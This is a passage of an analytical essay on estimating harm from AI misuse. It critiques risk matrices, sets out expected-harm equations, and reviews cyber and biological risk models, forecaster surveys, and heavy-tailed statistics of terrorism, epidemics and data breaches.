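| Attack on a power grid | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The attack on the power grid has the higher residual risk under the old labels, but the pathogen attack does under the new ones. Since both sets of labels contain the same information, the subtraction can't measure anything about the attacks. Points of inherent risk and points of control strength measure different things, so subtracting one from the other has no defined meaning. The weighted averages that banks use in money-laundering assessments have much the same weakness.

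Multiplication works when the inputs are real quantities, such as a number of attempts and the share of them that the controls miss.

Subtracting the control score from the inherent score can also work, if each point stands for a factor of ten. An inherent score of 5 would then mean 100,000 expected deaths a year. Controls that removed 90 percent of the harm would score 1. Controls that removed 99 percent would score 2, leaving a residual score of 3, or 1,000 expected deaths a year. Many matrices already have bands that grow roughly tenfold. But a developer who scores risk this way has to estimate the expected harm and the effect of the controls, and people who choose a matrix usually want to avoid making those estimates.

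### Is a rough rating better than an invented number?

Serious defenders of risk matrices argue that they are quick and need no training. A team can place forty risks on a grid in an afternoon, while a proper model of one risk may take months. This is a good reason for a company with a long list of ordinary hazards to start with a matrix. It is less persuasive for catastrophic misuse, since Anthropic's February report covers only four categories of catastrophe. A developer that spends months testing a model can use some of that time to estimate the risk properly.

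Defenders also say that filling in a matrix makes people talk to each other. Anthropic's experience is some evidence for this, although the company used words rather than a grid. The Next Web reports that the decision to raise the misalignment rating "was genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides.

The argument may have been partly about the word "low", though. Two executives can agree on the probability of a catastrophe and disagree about whether to call it low. They can also agree on "low" while one means 1 in 100 and the other means 1 in 10,000, and never discuss the disagreement that matters. Asking each of them for a probability range would reveal it within minutes.

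The best argument for matrices is that an openly vague rating is better than a precise number somebody made up. Nobody has measured the annual probability of an AI-assisted pandemic. If a developer publishes an estimate of 0.2 percent, people may quote it for years without knowing it was a guess.

Anthropic's August report can be used to test this because it gives some numbers alongside the verbal rating for new weapons. According to thezvi, it puts the chance that a given group attempts to make such a weapon at 1 to 10 percent, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1 to 10 percent, and the chance that someone then uses the weapon, deliberately or not, at 5 to 20 percent per decade. Multiplying the lowest figures gives 1 in 200,000, and multiplying the highest gives 1 in 500. The overall estimates he reports are ten times as high at both ends, from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which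 would fit about ten groups.

At ten million deaths, that is between 50 and 20,000 expected deaths a year. Anthropic thinks the damage could be at least ten times that of COVID-19, which would raise both figures. These are not estimates of Anthropic's residual risk, because it isn't clear how much of this risk its own models would add, but they show how much uncertainty the word "low" can leave.

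The numbers are mostly judgment, as defenders of matrices would expect. They are still more useful than a rating of "low", because a critic can say which number is wrong and has much less to work with when arguing that "low" should be "medium". thezvi thinks 5 to 20 percent is far too low for the chance of use, especially accidental use, and that large nations would try to build such a weapon more often if they expected to succeed. He also asks how many groups Anthropic has counted. Anthropic could answer each of these objections, or change an input and see how much the result changes.

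A matrix still requires guessing. To put a risk in the cell described earlier, somebody has to decide that its probability is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100. That is a numerical estimate with a wide range, which is not visible in the rating.

The defenders are right that a single figure can mislead more than a label. Anthropic could have published only the midpoint of its range on a logarithmic scale, 1 in 1,000 per decade, but that would have been more misleading than "low" because the ends of the range differ by a factor of 400. The defenders' argument is much weaker against a developer that publishes the whole range and explains where it came from.

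Matrices are still useful for screening. One of Cox's basic requirements is that every risk with the top rating should be larger than every risk with the bottom rating. A matrix that meets this requirement can reliably separate the two groups, even if it can't rank the risks within each group. But developers have already used capability thresholds to screen for catastrophic misuse. The risks that remain are nearly all rare and very severe, so they fall into a few cells at the edge of the grid.

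## Estimating misuse harm in numbers

A developer can estimate the harm itself, in deaths or dollars a year, instead of rating the risk. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, argue that such an estimate needs a scenario that traces the causal steps from the model to the harm. They treat a capability test score as only an input to the estimate.

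### The equation

The calculation goes one attack pathway at a time. A pathway is a kind of attack by a kind of attacker, such as amateurs who send phishing emails to trick people out of their passwords. For each pathway, the formula has the same three terms as Srivastava's:

expected harm = attempts a year × chance of success × harm per success

Anterola and colleagues add up the result over all pathways, then subtract the same sum for a world without AI:

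added harm = (sum over pathways with AI) − (sum over pathways without AI)

One of their pathways is ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment. They assume that without AI, criminals make 50,000 attempts a year against large companies, half of the attempts succeed, and each success costs 4 million dollars, for a total of 100 billion dollars a year. They then assume that a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview leads to 10 percent more attempts, and that 60 percent of these succeed:

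5,000 × 0.60 × $4 million = $12 billion of added harm

This estimate counts only the extra attempts. If the criminals behind the original 50,000 attempts also used the model and their success rate rose to 60 percent, total harm would be 132 billion dollars and added harm 32 billion. In this example, who uses the model therefore matters at least as much as how good it is.

The subtraction also doesn't give the marginal risk of a single release, since rivals' models may already offer criminals the same help.

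### Six steps from a scenario to a range

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out a detailed procedure for filling in the equation. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied it to nine kinds of cyberattack. The two teams overlap heavily, and most of the methodology's developers work at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation. The procedure has six steps:

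1. Choose the scenarios. Each combines an attacker, a target and a method. The researchers' categories allow 560 combinations, which they cut to nine, ranging from amateur phishing to espionage by states. They mostly kept attacks that were already common.
2. Break each scenario into parts: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success at each stage of the attack, and the damage from a success. The stages come from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of hackers' tactics.
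3. Estimate each part for a world without AI, from crime statistics, incident reports and security companies' data. A cybersecurity expert reviews the result.
4. Choose tests that indicate how capable an AI model is. The cyber study uses Cybench, a set of 40 hacking-competition puzzles, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software flaws.
5. Ask experts how AI would change each part. They see test tasks of increasing difficulty and answer questions of the form "if this is the hardest task the model can reliably solve, how often would these attackers get through this stage?"
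6. Combine the answers by Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a value for every part from the range an expert gave, multiplies the values to get a year's damage, and repeats this many times. The results form a range of possible damage with an average.

The stages matter because their probabilities multiply. In the scenario of a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized company, the baseline chances of success at seven stages are 60, 50, 70, 65, 90, 85 and 80 percent. Each is at least 50 percent, but the chance of getting through all seven is only 8.4 percent. Small improvements also compound. If AI raised each chance by a tenth of its value, so that 60 percent became 66, the chance of complete success would nearly double, to about 16 percent.

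Step five takes the most work. The ransomware scenario has ten parts and five levels of task difficulty, so each expert could face 50 questions. For each question, they gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lay in between. They answered once alone, discussed the results as a group, then answered again. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts and nine took part.

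Those nine covered one scenario. For the other eight, the researchers simulated experts by instructing five copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as people with different security backgrounds. One human expert then checked the answers for implausible values. Most of the cyber study's findings therefore depend on a language model's estimates of how much language models help criminals.

Murray and colleagues also tested whether a reviewer would notice bad baseline figures. They gave one expert a scenario in which they had falsified three of the twelve probabilities, along with the reasons for them, and he objected to all three. This is mildly encouraging, but they had warned him that some values might be false. For one stage they had changed 50 percent to 85, and he suggested 60. For another, he said only that the estimates felt "a little high".

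### Results for nine kinds of cyberattack

The cyber study assumes that attackers have full access to a model's dangerous abilities, so its results are closest to estimates of inherent risk, before any controls or exposure multiplier.

With the AI models of autumn 2025, estimated harm rose above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. Phishing by amateurs had the largest increase, because AI could already write personalised emails and collect information about victims. Estimated harm was higher still for a hypothetical AI that could solve every task in both tests. In some scenarios the increase came mainly from more attackers, and in others it came mainly from a higher success rate or greater damage.

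Estimated harm fell in the remaining two scenarios, espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts argued that current AI tools could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. But the estimates also fell partly because some baseline ranges were very lopsided, with a small chance of much higher values, and the simulated experts tended to replace them with narrower, more symmetric ones.

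Suppose an attack usually costs its victim 1 million dollars but costs 50 million one time in ten. The average is 5.9 million. An estimator who replaces this with "between 1 and 3 million" cuts the average by about two thirds, with no reason to think that attackers have become less effective.

Both human and simulated experts estimated the ransomware scenario for smaller companies. They nearly agreed on the chances of success, with an average gap of 6 percent and a maximum of 15 percent. For quantities such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, the simulated experts' estimates were up to 70 percent lower. These gaps compound when the estimates are multiplied, so if the estimates for attackers, attempts and damage were each 70 percent lower, the product would be 97 percent lower. The human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated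 experts' estimate.

The human experts' estimates were so skewed that more than three quarters of the simulated outcomes were below average. A minority of very damaging outcomes therefore had a large effect on the headline number. The human estimates also became more heavy-tailed as the hypothetical AI became more capable.

The two groups used the same method but disagreed so much that a reader who saw only one group's range would badly underestimate the uncertainty. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers for now. They publish the numbers so that experts can pinpoint their disagreements.

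The study's inputs also became outdated quickly. It assumed that current models could solve 55 percent of Cybench tasks. By July 2026, Anterola and colleagues put the best score at about 93 percent and rejected the test because it was too easy to show differences between new models. On this half of the evidence, models have nearly reached the level the study assumed for its hypothetical future.

### A 500-billion-dollar baseline

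Anterola and colleagues use a simpler method to make a much broader estimate. They start from the total damage that cybercrime does worldwide, which Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026) put at about 500 billion dollars a year. That figure draws on 27 earlier estimates. It combines global spending on cybersecurity with surveys of British businesses and American individuals, scaled up to the world, but leaves out stolen intellectual property and damaged reputations. Victims reported only 16.6 billion dollars in losses to the FBI in 2024, but this is a lower bound because many victims never report a crime.

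Anterola and colleagues divide the 500 billion among ten pathways and five tiers of attacker, then estimate what public access to a model like Mythos Preview would add. The table groups the pathways by tier.

| Attackers | Harm per success | Baseline, $ billion a year | Added by AI, $ billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-skill, high-volume | $10,000 to $20,000 | 120 | 26.4 |
| Email fraudsters and small ransomware groups | $250,000 to $550,000 | 140 | 23.3 |
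| Groups that take over large companies' networks | $4 million | 150 | 18.0 |
| Groups with unknown software flaws or access to suppliers | $50 million to $500 million | 60 | 0.2 |
| Attackers on infrastructure or whole nations | $3 billion to $10 billion | 30 | Less than 0.1 |
| Total | | 500 | 67.9 |

The attempts, success rates and damage in each baseline row were chosen so that the total would come to 500 billion. The split between petty and serious crime is therefore an assumption, and nearly three quarters of the added harm comes from the first two rows.

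Only the third row uses a direct measurement of an AI model. Its 60 percent success rate comes from the UK AI Security Institute's simulated company network, where Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in six of ten attempts. An earlier evaluation had recorded three completions. The total would be 55.9 billion dollars at 20 percent, the rate for GPT-5.5, and 49.9 billion at zero, so the best evidence in the calculation accounts for only about a quarter of the total.

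Even that evidence is open to dispute. Anterola and colleagues also estimate the success rate in the third row by multiplying the success rates of the seven ransomware stages. This gives 8.4 percent, about a seventh of the figure from the simulated network. They leave the discrepancy as an open question. The simulated network has no active defenders, which may explain some of it.

Other assumptions affect the total more. The estimate leaves out any help AI gives defenders. If better defences cancelled 75 percent of the added harm in the first two rows, the total would fall to 30.7 billion dollars. If existing criminals in the first three rows reached the same success rates as the newcomers, the total would rise to about 164 billion dollars. All of these totals are far above the one-billion-dollar reference point.

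For catastrophic misuse, however, the row that matters is the last one, which covers attacks that compromise a whole nation. The calculation adds about one attempt every four years, with a one in a thousand chance of success. At 10 billion dollars per success, the added harm is 2.4 million dollars a year. At the 10 percent success rate that the baseline gives to existing attackers of this kind, it would be 240 million. Anterola and colleagues chose the low rate because they did not think a model at this level would help elite state hackers much. They may be right, but no measurement supports the rate.

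### Why biological risk has no number yet

Anterola and colleagues apply the same equation to biological weapons but do not assign numbers to attempts or deaths. They divide an attack into six stages, from planning, through obtaining and preparing the agent, to releasing it and evading detection.

Language models mainly help with stages that depend on information. Suppose AI raises the chance of a sound plan from 50 to 100 percent, but the group has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting through everything else. Its overall chance rises from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 10,000. The risk has doubled, but nearly every attempt still fails for lack of hands-on skill or materials. The group planning the station attack would benefit much more, because it was missing advice at a practical stage.

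This reasoning can understate the risk if a model includes only one way to get past a stage. If there are three independent ways, each with a 10 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 27 percent. Anterola and colleagues also expect laboratory automation and AI tools for biological design to weaken the practical barriers over time.

The main obstacle to a numerical threshold is the lack of past attacks to check the estimates against. Data on breaches and losses can show that a cybercrime estimate is wrong. But for sophisticated biological attacks, the modern base rate is effectively zero, nobody has observed how often a complete attempt succeeds, and the death toll is hypothetical.

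Tests of AI models only partly fill this gap. Anterola and colleagues looked for a test that models had not already mastered, that the field had validated, and that covered the whole chain of stages, but found none. Anthropic's trials with human participants come closest. Help from Claude Opus 4 multiplied participants' scores for written laboratory plans by 1.82, and help from Opus 4.5 multiplied them by 1.97, just short of the factor of two that Anthropic had set as a warning sign. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The samples were small and the results came without error ranges, so these differences may be noise.

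Anterola and colleagues describe a possible threshold. A model would cross it if experts' estimates, combined by Monte Carlo simulation, showed that the model multiplied the chance of a successful attack by more than a preset factor, such as two. The increase would have to come mainly from the practical stages, because models have already mastered much of the planning. Nobody has yet published the estimates needed to apply this threshold.

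### Asking forecasters for the probability

Another approach is to skip the stages and ask people directly how likely a catastrophe is. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled forecasters. It defined the catastrophe as a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert gave these annual probabilities:

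| Situation | Chance per year | Minimum expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI reaches the capability in question | 0.3 percent | 300 |
| After AI matches a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test | 1.5 percent | 1,500 |
| The same capability, with strong safeguards | 0.4 percent | 400 |

The last column multiplies each probability by 100,000 deaths, the smallest toll that counts, so the true expected toll would be higher. According to the median forecasts, the safeguards (mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders and protections on AI models) would remove about 92 percent of the risk that the capability adds. A developer could not credit all of that reduction to its own controls, because the companies that sell the DNA would do the screening.

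Most of the experts did not expect AI to reach this capability until after 2030. The institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio then found that OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had already reached it. If the experts' answers were consistent, they should have put the annual risk without the extra safeguards at around 1.5 percent already.

An expert surprised by how early a model passed the test might reasonably conclude that passing it means less than they had thought. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues gives some support to that view, because models did not clearly help novices complete a sequence of tasks. But experts who were wrong about the timing by five years or more may also be overestimating or underestimating the risk.

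Direct forecasts can include routes to harm that no modeller wrote down, but a reader cannot tell which part of the equation an expert had in mind. Two experts who both answer 1.5 percent may disagree completely about how many groups would try and how often they would succeed. A median also does not show how high the most worried experts' estimates were.

### Harm per success, the weakest input

Researchers can partly measure attempts and success rates. Police and security companies count attacks, test networks show how often a model's attacks succeed, and laboratory trials show whether novices can complete a task. No comparable measurements exist for the harm from a catastrophic success, so someone has to choose a figure or a distribution.

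| Estimate | What counts as a catastrophe | Harm per success | Upper end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine cyber scenarios | No cut-off, since all economic damage counts | A range from experts | A maximum that no draw can exceed |
| Anterola and colleagues, cyber | No cut-off for an incident; one billion dollars a year as a reference for the total | One fixed figure per pathway | 10 billion dollars, for an attack on a whole nation |
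| Anterola and colleagues, biological | Mass casualties, in the scenarios that matter most | No figure | None, because the calculation stops earlier |
| Forecasting Research Institute | More than 100,000 deaths | Not asked | None, so 100,001 deaths and 100 million count alike |

The forecast is an exceedance probability, the probability that harm is greater than a stated size. It doesn't require a maximum, but it also doesn't measure how far the harm might exceed that size. The 1.5 percent forecast would mean 1,500 expected deaths a year if every such epidemic killed 100,000 people, but 150,000 if every one killed ten million.

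In the nine cyber scenarios, the simulation draws damage from a PERT distribution, a curve defined by a minimum, a most likely value and a maximum. Its average is

(minimum + 4 × most likely value + maximum) ÷ 6

Suppose the minimum damage is $100,000, the most likely is $1 million, and the maximum is $10 million. The average is $2.35 million. If the maximum is $100 million instead, the average rises to $17.35 million, more than seven times as much, with the same most likely value. An expert can learn a lot about the most likely value from past attacks, but often very little about the maximum.

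Running the simulation more times doesn't help, because no draw can exceed the maximum that the researchers fitted to the experts' answers. The ranges also describe the experts' uncertainty about the average attack and leave out how much attacks differ. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method therefore probably underestimates total harm when harm is heavy-tailed, and they recommend a separate model for extreme events. Touzet and colleagues also say that AI risk modelling still needs better technical methods for such events.

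## The evidence that catastrophic harm is heavy-tailed

The need for a separate model of extreme misuse depends on how much harm varies between events. No catastrophic misuse of AI is on record, so the evidence comes from related harms, mainly terrorist attacks, epidemics and data breaches. In all three, a small share of events has caused a large share of the damage.

### The tail index

Researchers often describe such records with a power law, in which the probability of exceeding a given size falls by the same factor each time the size doubles. Above some starting size u, the formula is

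probability that harm exceeds x = (u/x)ᵅ

The exponent α (alpha) is the tail index, and a smaller index means a heavier tail. With an index of 2, events at least ten times as large are a hundred times as rare. With an index of 1, they are ten times as rare, and with 0.5, about three times as rare. If the index is 1 or less, the theoretical average is infinite, because larger events don't become rare fast enough to offset their size.

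Some papers instead report the exponent of the density, which describes how often events near a given size occur. This exponent is one more than the tail index, so a density exponent of 2.4 means a tail index of 1.4. A reader who forgets to subtract one will think the tail is much lighter than it is.

### Terrorist attacks

*On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (Clauset, Young and Gleditsch, 2007) uses a database of terrorist attacks worldwide since 1968. By June 2006 the database contained 9,101 attacks that had killed at least one person. These attacks killed about four people on average. The paper fits a power law by maximum likelihood, which picks the curve that makes the observed deaths most probable. The power law fits attacks that killed at least 12 people, of which there were 547, and its density exponent is 2.38 ± 0.06. The tail index is one less than this exponent, about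 1.38, so attacks that kill at least 120 people are about one twenty-fourth as common as attacks that kill at least 12.

The deadliest attack in the database, on New York on 11 September 2001, killed 2,749 people, about 7 percent of all deaths it records. Clauset and Woodard (2012), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, tested whether the attack was an outlier. They removed it from a larger version of the database, fitted curves to the remaining attacks, and calculated the chance of at least one attack that large between 1968 and 2007. The power law, with a tail index of 1.4, gave about 30 percent. Two other curves that fitted about equally well gave 19 and 11 percent, so an attack of this size was not especially surprising.

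The tail index depends on which attacks a researcher pools. For attacks where the attackers and the target came from different countries, the density exponent was 1.93, which gives a tail index of 0.93 and an infinite theoretical average.

### Epidemics

Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, studied 72 epidemics between 429 BC and 2020 that each killed more than 1,000 people. By their figures, the Black Death killed 137.5 million people, 39 percent of all the deaths in the list, and the four largest epidemics together account for 82 percent.

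A power law has no upper limit, but an epidemic cannot kill more people than exist. Cirillo and Taleb therefore rescaled the death tolls so that the world population of 7.7 billion became infinity, while much smaller tolls hardly changed. They then fitted a curve to the roughly 25 epidemics that killed more than about 200,000 people. The tail index is about 0.62 (they report its inverse, 1.62), so the average of the rescaled tolls is infinite. Reversing the rescaling gives a finite average of 20.1 million deaths for epidemics above the threshold, compared with an average of 13.9 million in the historical record.

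The estimate is rough because there have been so few large epidemics. A 95 percent interval for the tail index runs from about 0.4 to 1.7, which includes values with a finite average. Cirillo and Taleb acknowledge that more data could support a finite average.

Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, compiled 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945, with death tolls and durations for 182. They left out later epidemics because vaccines and treatments had begun to end epidemics early. Their exponent of 0.71 describes the exceedance probability, so it needs no subtraction. But the exponent is for intensity, which is deaths per year as a share of world population. A disease that kills steadily for decades can have a huge death toll but a low intensity, so the close match with 0.62 is partly a coincidence.

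Marani and colleagues also found that the frequency of epidemics changed a lot while the distribution of their intensity stayed much the same. They estimate that an epidemic at least as intense as the 1918 influenza would occur once in 91 years at the frequency of epidemics at that time, and once in 400 years at the recent frequency.

### Data breaches

Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, counted the personal identities lost in 956 breaches, mainly in the United States, between 2000 and 2008. For breaches of more than about 70,000 identities, the tail index was 0.7 ± 0.1. This too is already an exceedance exponent.

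Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette (2015), in *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy*, repeated the analysis with 619 breaches of more than 50,000 records between 2007 and April 2015. Breaches of that size made up less than a tenth of all breaches but about 99 percent of the stolen records. The tail index fell from 0.57 to 0.37 over the period, so the tail became heavier. They also detected a growing maximum breach size of about 200 million records.

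Both studies count records rather than financial losses, so they treat a million email addresses the same as a million medical files. They provide good evidence that the reach of an intrusion is heavy-tailed, weaker evidence about financial damage, and no evidence about deaths.

| Source | What it measures | Published figure | Tail index | How much rarer events ten times as large are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
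| Clauset and colleagues | Deaths per terrorist attack | Density exponent 2.38 | 1.38 | 24 times |
| Cirillo and Taleb | Deaths per epidemic | Inverse index 1.62 | 0.62 | 4 times |
| Marani and colleagues | Intensity of epidemics | Exceedance exponent 0.71 | 0.71 | 5 times |
| Maillart and Sornette | Identities lost per breach | Exceedance exponent 0.7 | 0.7 | 5 times |
| Wheatley and colleagues | Records lost per breach, 2015 | Exceedance exponent 0.37 | 0.37 | 2.3 times |

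The last column ignores upper limits, which make the very largest events rarer than this.

### Why some harms grow so large

An infection that passes from person to person keeps spreading without further work from the attacker, so the harm continues long after the attack. Suppose an outbreak keeps doubling in size, with a 35 percent chance of stopping after each doubling. Only 1.3 percent of outbreaks get through ten doublings, growing about a thousandfold. Each doubling in size multiplies the exceedance probability by 0.65, so outbreak sizes follow a power law with a tail index of 0.62. I chose 35 percent to match Cirillo and Taleb's estimate of the tail index. With a 50 percent chance of stopping, the index would be exactly 1.

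Taleb (2020) argues in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* that death tolls can differ enormously between epidemics even when their growth rates differ only mildly, because deaths grow exponentially with the growth rate.

*Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (Corral, 2020) gives a theoretical reason to expect a power law, although Corral disputes the statistics behind Cirillo and Taleb's claim. In a simple model, each infected person infects R others on average. Outbreaks die out quickly if R is below 1 and can grow without limit if it is above 1. If R is exactly 1, their sizes follow a power law with a tail index of one half. R may stay near 1 for much of a large epidemic, because people respond with measures that push it down. Corral stresses that the model is highly idealised.

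Software can spread harm in a similar way. A flaw in a program that runs on millions of machines exists on all of them until someone repairs it, and an attacker who has automated one break-in can repeat it cheaply. Maillart and Sornette infer something similar about theft inside a single organisation, where taking a large number of records takes little more effort than taking a few. The size of a loss therefore depends mostly on the size of the victim:

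- The number of organisations above a given size falls with a tail index of about 1.
- The largest losses grow as the size of the organisation to the power 1.3.
- Losses should therefore have a tail index of about 1 ÷ 1.3, or 0.77, which is close to the measured 0.7.

One failure can also cause others. In June 2017, attackers hid destructive software called NotPetya in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. It spread to shipping, drug and food companies around the world, and the US government estimated the damage at about $10 billion. Wheatley and colleagues compare cyber risks with earthquakes and financial crashes, in which failures can also spread through a system.

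Clauset and colleagues found power laws even for shootings, which have none of these mechanisms. The attacker has to aim at each victim, carry the ammunition, and keep going until the police arrive, so each further death takes about as much effort as the last, which might suggest a light tail. The tail index for the number of people killed or injured was 1.37 for firearms and 1.6 for knives.

Differences between attackers may explain this, since a large armed group can do far more than one person. *A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks* (Clauset and a co-author, 2009) models terrorist cells that merge and break up, and predicts a density exponent of 2.5, equivalent to a tail index of 1.5. Harms that depend on the attacker's effort can thus also be heavy-tailed, but their tails are lighter than those of epidemics and breaches. The worst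 knife attack in the database killed or injured 107 people.

### Deliberate biological attacks

Clauset and colleagues' database contains only 19 chemical or biological attacks with casualties. The fitted tail index for people killed or injured is 0.5, give or take 0.2, the heaviest tail of any weapon type. This heaviness comes almost entirely from the sarin attack on the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995, which accounts for 96 percent of the casualties in the category. Clauset and Young's *Scale Invariance in Global Terrorism* lists more than 5,000 people injured or killed in that attack, but Clauset and colleagues think the recorded figure is too high.

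The 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway killed 14 people, including one who died of her injuries in 2020. The anthrax letters sent in the United States in 2001 killed five and made 17 others ill. Sarin is a chemical, and inhaled anthrax does not normally spread from person to person, so neither attack could have started an epidemic. No modern terrorist attack has caused mass deaths with a contagious pathogen, so there is no data from which to estimate how the severity of such attacks varies.

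Natural epidemics are the nearest substitute for data on biological attacks, but the historical lists contain only outbreaks that had already taken hold, whereas many attacks would fail before infecting anyone. The tail index can therefore help estimate how bad a successful attack might be, but not how likely an attack is to succeed. Clauset and Woodard note that the rarity of chemical and biological attacks at every size has outweighed their heavier tail.

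Attackers might also cause worse epidemics than natural ones, because they could choose a dangerous pathogen, modify it, and release it in several cities at once. But most of the worst epidemics struck people who had no vaccines and did not know how disease spread. It isn't obvious which difference matters more.

### Short and biased records

Corral points out that Cirillo and Taleb's list has one epidemic between 750 and 1450, the Black Death, and eleven since 2008. This is because people recorded more epidemics, not because epidemics became hundreds of times more common. A single history of epidemics in Spain includes ten that each killed more than 10,000 people but are missing from the list.

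Cirillo and Taleb tried to allow for poor data by randomly changing each death toll by up to 20 percent in 10,000 copies of the list, and by removing one to seven epidemics from each of another 10,000 copies. The results consistently indicated a tail index below 1. Corral rightly replies that resampling cannot correct the bias from unrecorded epidemics, because they are missing from every copy.

A few events still dominate the total despite this objection. Adding ten Spanish epidemics with tens of thousands of deaths each would barely change the Black Death's share. Even if the Black Death killed 75 million people, the lowest estimate in the list, it would account for about a quarter of the total. When Corral restricted the data to epidemics from 1485 to 2000, which excludes the Black Death, his fitted tail index moved only from 0.34 to 0.33. Estimates of how often large epidemics happen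 are much less reliable, because they depend directly on how many events are missing from the list.

### Power law or lognormal

In a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of the harm follows a bell curve. The distribution can look like a power law whose tail index rises slowly as harms get larger, and its average is always finite. In 2007, Clauset and colleagues rejected it for terrorist attacks, but Clauset and Woodard could not rule it out with their larger dataset.

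Corral fitted a lognormal to all 72 epidemics and then drew artificial epidemics from it. The artificial data looked the same as the real data on the tests that Cirillo and Taleb had used. His fitted tail index also rose as he restricted the data to larger epidemics, from 0.34 above 33,000 deaths to 0.45 above 360,000, and to more than 1 at the highest cut-offs. A lognormal would produce this pattern. A power law adequately described the 21 largest epidemics, but one also fit the largest artificial epidemics.

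Corral's power law and lognormal curves differ mainly at sizes that no epidemic has reached. Among epidemics with more than 33,000 deaths, 14 percent would kill more than 10 million people under the power law, and 11 percent would under the lognormal. For more than a billion deaths, the figures are 2.9 percent and 0.4 percent.

Corral's objection rules out an infinite average but not a heavy tail, because a lognormal this wide is also heavy-tailed. Corral calculates that, under his lognormal, an epidemic that has already killed a million people would end up killing about 109 million on average. He considers this figure exaggerated and offers it only as a mathematical exercise, but he concludes from it that nobody should disregard the risk from a lognormal tail.

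### Physical upper limits

An epidemic can't kill more people than exist, so the true average death toll must be finite. But this limit is so high that it hardly affects the tolls on record. The Black Death's toll was equal to less than 2 percent of the 2020 world population. The average therefore depends heavily on rare events near the limit, and *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (2020) warns that with tails like those of pandemics, the mean is so far out in the tail that one almost never observes it.

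Nobody has data on how the probability falls as harm approaches the limit. In an earlier conference abstract, Marani and colleagues estimated that a pandemic that kills most of humanity would now occur, on average, more often than once every 12,000 years. They had to extend their curve far beyond any epidemic they observed, so this estimate deserves much less confidence than their figure for an epidemic like that of 1918.

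A limit estimated from past events can also be much too low. Wheatley and colleagues estimated that a data breach could expose at most about 200 million records, and expected that limit to grow by half within five years. In 2017 Yahoo disclosed that a 2013 breach had affected all three billion of its accounts.

### A future unlike the record

Clauset and Woodard's forecasts assume that the process behind terrorism stays roughly the same. Even under that assumption, their estimates of the chance that an attack as deadly as the one on New York in 2001 would occur between 2012 and 2021 ranged from 4 to 94 percent, depending on the curve fitted to past attacks and the number of attacks assumed for the period. In a published discussion of the paper, White (2013) objected to predicting rare events from history alone. Paddock (2013) reports in an editorial in the same journal that discussants also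 questioned whether terrorist attacks are independent.

AI strengthens this objection. It could help small groups obtain a contagious pathogen, or automate intrusions so that reaching another thousand victims takes almost no extra effort. The amount of harm would then depend less on the attacker's effort and more on how far the harm can spread by itself. AI could also help defenders detect outbreaks, develop vaccines and repair software sooner.

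Small changes in the chance that an outbreak stops could greatly change how often very large outbreaks occur. In the example of the doubling outbreak, suppose better defences raise the chance of stopping after each doubling from 35 to 50 percent. Outbreaks that reach twenty doublings, and so grow about a millionfold, become roughly 190 times rarer. If the chance of stopping falls to 20 percent instead, they become about 64 times more common.

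Past tail indices are poor forecasts of AI misuse because they can change substantially within years. The index for data breaches fell by about a third in eight years, well before current models existed. The mechanisms that spread harm are a firmer basis for expecting a heavy tail, because pathogens will still spread between people and millions of machines will still share software. A developer that treats all successful attacks as about equally harmful would need evidence that something reliably stops the spread early.

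## What a heavy tail does to a residual-risk estimate

A residual-risk estimate multiplies the number of attacks that get through by the average harm per attack. If harm has a heavy tail, most of that average can come from attacks far worse than any on record. A modest change in the assumed tail can then alter the estimate more than the controls do.

### The average attack under a power law

Suppose that every successful attack kills at least 10 people and that deaths follow a power law, which statisticians also call a Pareto law. With tail index α, the exceedance probability is

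probability that an attack kills more than x people = (10/x)ᵅ

The average of a quantity that is never negative equals the area under its exceedance curve. Up to 10 deaths the probability is 1, so this stretch of the curve adds 10 to the average. If α is greater than 1, the rest adds 10 ÷ (α − 1), and

average deaths per attack = 10 + 10 ÷ (α − 1) = 10α ÷ (α − 1)

The average is 30 at a tail index of 1.5, 110 at 1.1, and 1,010 at 1.01. It is infinite at 1 or below.

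Now suppose the limit is 8 billion deaths, roughly everyone alive, and count anything larger as 8 billion. The average is then finite for every index. If r is the ratio of the limit to the minimum, here 800 million, the formula is

capped average = 10 + 10 × (r¹⁻ᵅ − 1) ÷ (1 − α)

When α is exactly 1, the capped average is 10 + 10 × ln r. The last two columns of the table assume that one attack succeeds every ten years without controls, and that a control stops 99 percent of attacks, whatever their size.

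| Tail index | Average deaths per attack, no limit | Average, limit of 8 billion | Expected deaths a year, no control | Expected deaths a year, with the control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 30 | 30 | 3 | 0.03 |
| 1.0 | Infinite | 215 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
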